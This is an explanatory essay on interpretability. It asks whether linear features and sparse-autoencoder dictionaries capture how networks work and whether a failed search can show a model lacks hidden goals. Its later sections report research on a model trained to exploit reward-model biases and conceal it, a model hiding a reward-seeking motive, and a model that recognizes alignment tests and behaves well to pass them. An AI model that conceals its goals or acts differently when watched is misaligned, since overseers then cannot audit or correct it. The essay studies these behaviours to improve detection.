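The largest network shows that a successful intervention isn't enough to establish how a network works. It has a separate subspace for each position, yet edits based on size still succeed 94 percent of the time. The researchers suspect these edits work because all the networks store symbols by closing gates in sequence, which the size-based method can imitate. For this network, the size-based "onion" model may be useful for calculation without describing how the network stores positions.

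### Fillers and roles

A different kind of structure could lie behind latents that work perfectly well. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks combine fillers, such as words, with roles, such as subject and object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a table of numbers, called their tensor product, and the representation is the sum of these tables:

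h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The filler-role sum changes if the actor and the chef trade places in "the actor will see the chef", while an unordered list of the words stays the same. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can also recover the filler of any role from the sum.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences of that form, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Their formula explained more than 90 percent of the variance in three models that turn sentences into vectors, and more than 60 percent in three language models. They used it to construct SAEs that explained 96 percent of the variance on average, nearly as much as trained SAEs. They also used the formula to predict the effect of replacing one sentence's activation with another's. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

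These results are compatible with the linear account, because a filler-role sum is still a sum of directions. A dictionary could describe it with 159 latents, one for each occupation as subject, each occupation as object and each verb. But such a list treats "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as unrelated, whereas on the filler-role account they share a vector. The accounts therefore make different predictions about combinations missing from the training data. In an exploratory test, the filler-role formula generalized to combinations that Zhang and McCoy had held out. This is promising, though they specified the fillers and roles by hand and used a single sentence pattern.

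The onion fits the same formula if each role is a single number, such as 1, 0.1 or 0.01. Single numbers can't be linearly independent, so no linear operation can recover the symbol in a given position. Zhang and McCoy suggest that their account covers cases like the onion, but their sequence networks had activations with 256 entries, a size at which the pair method already worked 97 percent of the time.

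### Smith's argument against the strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, who distinguished the weak and strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis, also made a more general argument in 2024. It concerns the view that every variable in a network is a direction and that every direction has one meaning, which people can understand in isolation. On that view, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. The argument runs roughly as follows:

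1. Researchers have found many directions that stand for recognizable things, but this shows only that some variables are directions.
2. The world has no fixed stock of simple concepts for directions to match. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds.
3. A variable can matter without standing for anything in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program.
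4. A system can have knowledge that it doesn't store as a variable. A chess program may prefer one move after a long search without storing its reasons anywhere.
5. So even a very long list of features would probably not be a complete description.

Researchers have mostly searched with methods that can find only linear features, so their successes are a biased sample. This weakens one reply a defender could make to the first premise, that so many successes make it likely that nearly all features are linear. The onion representation is a counterexample to the stronger claim that all features are linear.

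The second premise counts only against the claim about human concepts. A network's variables could all be directions even if nobody understood them, as Smith accepts.

The Haiku case partly supports the third premise. Gurnee and colleagues first saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and understood them only after testing them on specially constructed text. But those latents did turn out to describe the text.

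One could reply to the fourth premise that a chess program must store positions and scores during its search, and that these could be directions. That is true, but a list of those directions would still leave out the program's rules for using them. Smith's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that a list of features is *complete*. It gives little reason to doubt the features already on the list, and Smith thinks the evidence for many of them is good.

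### What would make linear features a mere calculating device

We can't answer this for all features at once, because the same method that failed on a network with 64 entries succeeded on one with 1,024. The test has to concern one variable, in one network, for one kind of behavior. Four findings would count against a realist reading:

1. Changing the latents doesn't control the behavior, but changing something else of similar complexity does. In the two smallest symbol-repeating networks, for example, edits to linear subspaces failed and edits based on size usually worked.
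2. The latents' values don't mean what users take them to mean, as in the onion.
3. The latents predict the effects of interventions on familiar inputs but not on new combinations or intermediate values that the network handles normally.
4. A different set of latents covering the same subspace predicts interventions equally well. This counts against the individual latents but not against the subspace.

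The first two findings would be enough to reject the linear account of that variable. The third would show that the account resembles a lookup table. The fourth would support a plane or curve instead, as with the days of the week. A shorter rival description isn't enough by itself to reject the linear account, since the longer one may also be true. A residual isn't enough either, since it may not affect the behavior.

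Researchers could apply the fourth criterion to Haiku by moving all ten count latents half a step along the curve and repeating the interventions. If the shifted latents predicted line breaks equally well, the original ranges would be only a choice of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues found similar count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, which gives some reason to expect the original ranges to predict better. If the original ranges did predict better, Haiku's representation of the count would be less like a smooth curve and more like a set of separate units.

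## Inferring from a feature dictionary that a network lacks a capability or goal

Even if every latent in a dictionary matches a variable that the network uses, the dictionary could still leave out other variables. Such omissions matter most when someone cites a dictionary as evidence that a network lacks something, such as the ability to design a weapon or the goal of deceiving its users. In an online discussion of Google DeepMind's work, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that many people had seen SAEs as a step toward "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on interpretability being exhaustive and highly accurate.

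### The argument from absence

Let G be the capability or goal in question. The argument is:

1. Researchers searched a dictionary and found no latent for G, or found one that was never active in their tests.
2. If the network had G, they would have found an active latent for it.
3. So the network lacks G.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and researchers can check the first premise. The second holds only if the dictionary is complete, at least with respect to G. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* expresses doubt that anyone can rigorously prove a network has no circuits for deception, because researchers may have missed them.

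A dictionary can explain a great deal without being complete. The frictionless formula explains why a block speeds up on a 30-degree slope, but this doesn't show that the slope has no friction. Similarly, G may make no difference to the behavior a dictionary explains, so explaining that behavior gives us little reason to accept the second premise.

A failed search can still be good evidence that something is absent if there is independent reason to think the search would have found it if it existed. Astronomers could treat their failed searches for Vulcan as evidence against its existence because a planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury's orbit should have been visible.

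### What a failed search is worth

Suppose researchers think there is a 20 percent chance that a network has some capability or goal G, and a 60 percent chance that their search would find a latent for G if the network has it. Of 1,000 such networks, 200 would have G, and the search would miss it in 80 of them. If there are no false alarms, the search would also find nothing in the 800 networks without G. So 80 of the 880 networks in which the search finds nothing, or about 9 percent, would have G.

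With a detection rate of 95 percent, the search would miss only 10 of the 200, and the figure would fall to 10 out of 810, or 1.2 percent. In general, if p is the initial probability and d the detection rate, the probability of G after a failed search is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The second premise in effect sets the detection rate, d, to 100 percent. Getting from 20 percent down to 0.1 percent would require a detection rate of about 99.6 percent.

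A second search also helps, but less so if it misses G in the same networks as the first. Suppose two searches each have a 60 percent detection rate and their misses are unrelated. Both will fail in 32 of the 200 networks with G, and the probability that a network has G when neither search finds it falls to 3.8 percent. If the second search misses G in exactly the same networks as the first, the probability stays at 9 percent. Searches using two dictionaries trained on the same text probably share many of their misses.

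### The London boroughs

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured something close to a detection rate for dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a prompt that named a concept, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had the model describe what each responded to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept.

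Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the search of the largest dictionary, which had about 34 million latents, found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Concluding from a failed search that Sonnet didn't know a borough would have been wrong for roughly 13 of them.

Templeton and colleagues tested how a dictionary's coverage of a concept depends on the concept's frequency. They looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and estimated each concept's frequency from a sample of text like the dictionaries' training data. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one over the number of live latents, meaning those active at least once in 10 million tokens. About 65 percent of the largest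 dictionary's latents were dead, which left about 12 million live ones, so its threshold was near one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to reach a threshold of one occurrence in a billion tokens.

A hidden goal could be harder to find than a borough because auditors may not know what would activate it, whereas the researchers knew which prompt to use for each borough. A goal that influenced most of a network's answers could be easier to find, but only if the dictionary's training data included such answers.

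### Latents that stay inactive

Even if a dictionary has a latent for G, the latent may be inactive when G is influencing the network. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activated a latent and had a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. Larger dictionaries cover more concepts, but their latents were less sensitive on average. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries with about a million.

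Some latents that were easy to interpret had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in one of the largest dictionaries, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79 percent of the new passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of passages that had activated it, so flaws in the new passages do not explain the failures. Feature absorption is one known cause of such failures.

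These averages may be too optimistic for a hidden goal. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and latents that needed more context than a short excerpt provides. Together, these made up 79 percent of the latents they sampled from the million-latent dictionaries. A latent for a hidden goal could easily be in both groups.

The chance of detecting G on one passage is the dictionary's coverage multiplied by the latent's sensitivity. If a dictionary has a 60 percent chance of containing a latent for G, and the latent has an 86 percent chance of being active on a passage where G is at work, the detection rate is 0.6 × 0.86, or about 52 percent. A failed search then lowers the probability of G from 20 to about 11 percent. Testing more passages raises the detection rate, up to 60 percent, if the latent's failures are random. It doesn't help if the latent misses the same kind of case every time,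 as the "starts with S" latent missed "short".

### Harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts given to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They reported that a dictionary had no good latent for harmful intent, although researchers could easily read it from the network's activations. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others looked harmful but only asked for something harmless, such as repeating a dangerous request in capitals.

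A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, meaning that it almost always ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single latent could separate even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the raw probe on unfamiliar prompts, and training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap. Similarly, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of other methods gave no consistent improvement.

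Marks objected that probes limited to a few latents don't test whether a dictionary is complete, because even with a perfect dictionary they might generalize no better than a probe that uses the whole activation. This is a fair objection to the sparse-probe results, but it doesn't apply to the probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the dictionary's entire reconstruction. On familiar prompts, that probe's AUROC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe trained on the raw activations. On unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower. Given one positive and one negative unfamiliar prompt, the reconstruction probe ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 20, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the raw probe. This suggests that some of the information needed to recognize unfamiliar cases was in the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

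Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations, including missing latents and latents that don't match concepts cleanly. Another possibility is that the network has no single variable for harmful intent and the probe combines many concepts. In that case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for harmful intent, and it would be wrong to infer from this that the network can't recognize harmful intent.

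### Goals without a latent of their own

A network can also represent something by combining latents. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If G depends on three latents, and a dictionary has a 60 percent chance of containing each one, independently of the others, it has only a 22 percent chance of containing all three. If researchers can recognize G only from all three, a failed search lowers the probability of G from 20 to about 16 percent. Other goals might lie along a curve, be encoded by size like the symbols in the onion representation, or depend on attention patterns that the dictionary doesn't explain.

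A goal might not be a variable. Suppose a model has learned 50 separate habits, each of which earns high marks from whoever grades its answers. On familiar tasks it would behave much like a model with the goal of getting high marks, but it might have no variable for marks. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling the model about a new preference of the graders, which only a model with the goal should start catering to. They can't tell from the absence of a latent for "high marks" whether the model would pass this test.

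### A goal that researchers planted

Researchers at Anthropic built a model with a goal of roughly this kind to test auditing methods. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on text that included made-up documents about a University of Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in every recipe and asked for tips.

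In a 2025 exercise, SAEs helped auditing teams discover a model's hidden objective. The researchers had planted the objective, so they could be sure the auditors had found something real. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behavior back to the training data. Marks adds that semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs for this task.

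Whether auditors find a model's goal can depend heavily on the dictionary's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a later experiment in which AI auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the made-up documents and failed with one trained on data that did not, although the model had the same goal both times. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version with an SAE trained only on general text, auditors found latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias.

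Auditors who had other interpretability tools but no access to the training data identified the goal less than 3 percent of the time. At a detection rate of 3 percent, an audit that finds nothing would lower a prior probability of 20 percent that the model has a hidden goal to 19.5 percent.

### Reading activations as text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which reconstruct activations from written descriptions, don't assume that activations are sparse sums of features, so in principle they can pick up information that the network stores nonlinearly. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

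Auditors using NLAs, still without the training data, found the planted goal 12 to 15 percent of the time. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models. That is a large improvement, but a failed audit still lowers the probability of a goal only from 20 to about 18 percent. Ten independent audits with a 13 percent detection rate would find the goal 75 percent of the time, and if all ten failed, the probability of a goal would fall to about 6 percent. Real audits are unlikely to be independent, though. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer often included specific biases but never reward models, so an audit repeated at that layer would probably have missed the goal again.

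NLAs can also miss something that the model writes in its response. In a simulated test of whether it would use blackmail, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from each response, and it detected this suspicion less often than the model expressed it. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even for tokens next to where the model wrote it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a network may hold information that it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor.

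A positive result from an NLA also needs checking, because the descriptions contain inventions. One description of a couplet about a carrot quoted a nonexistent line about a white jacket. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. In the Haiku audit, the part of the NLA that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the made-up study and could have mentioned reward models from memory. Such a mention would still show that the altered model had learned about the study, but not that it was using that information at that moment.

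Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA had described something that affected behavior. They gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that offered a reward for even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one activation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a change in a random direction. Small changes to the prompt altered the behavior, but the result connects the description to what the model did.

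Because SAEs and NLAs fail for partly different reasons, failed searches with both are better evidence of absence than failed searches with two SAEs. But both could still miss a goal that has no effect on the layer they read.

### Which claims the evidence supports

A latent that is reliably active when a concept appears supports the claim that the network has information about that concept, but it is little evidence about the network's goals. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Sonnet, but caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Suppose 95 percent of models with the goal of deceiving users have a latent for deception, and so do 90 percent of models without that goal. If the probability that a model has the goal starts at 20 percent, finding the latent raises it only to 21 percent, and not finding it lowers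 it to 11 percent. The earlier calculation gave 1.2 percent for the same 95 percent detection rate because it assumed no false alarms.

If changing a latent changes the network's behavior on some inputs, this supports a stronger claim of presence, that its behavior on those inputs depends on the corresponding direction. To show that the direction is part of a goal, researchers would also have to find that it steers behavior toward the same outcome in varied situations, including new ones.

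A failed search is stronger evidence of absence when the search has a higher detection rate. Researchers could estimate that rate by planting goals in many models and counting how many their auditors find, but the estimate would be rough. If auditors found 19 out of 20, the true rate might still be 80 percent, since auditors with that rate would find at least 19 about 7 percent of the time. A failed search would then leave a probability of about 5 percent that the model has such a goal. The planted goals would also have to resemble those that ordinary training might produce, and nobody knows how closely they do.

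Researchers can support a narrower claim of absence without a complete dictionary. If they replace the residual and every latent outside their explanation with average values, and the network's output stays the same, then nothing they removed was necessary for that output, including anything the dictionary missed. They would still have to check that the removed parts don't cancel one another and that the latents they kept don't represent G under a different label. Even then, the network could still have G, because the result would show only that G wasn't needed for that output at the layers they altered.

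Behavioral tests, like feature dictionaries, can fail to reveal a capability or goal that a network has. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations and ran the tests again, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. They needed only one direction that affected whether the model treated the situation as a test, not a complete list of its features.
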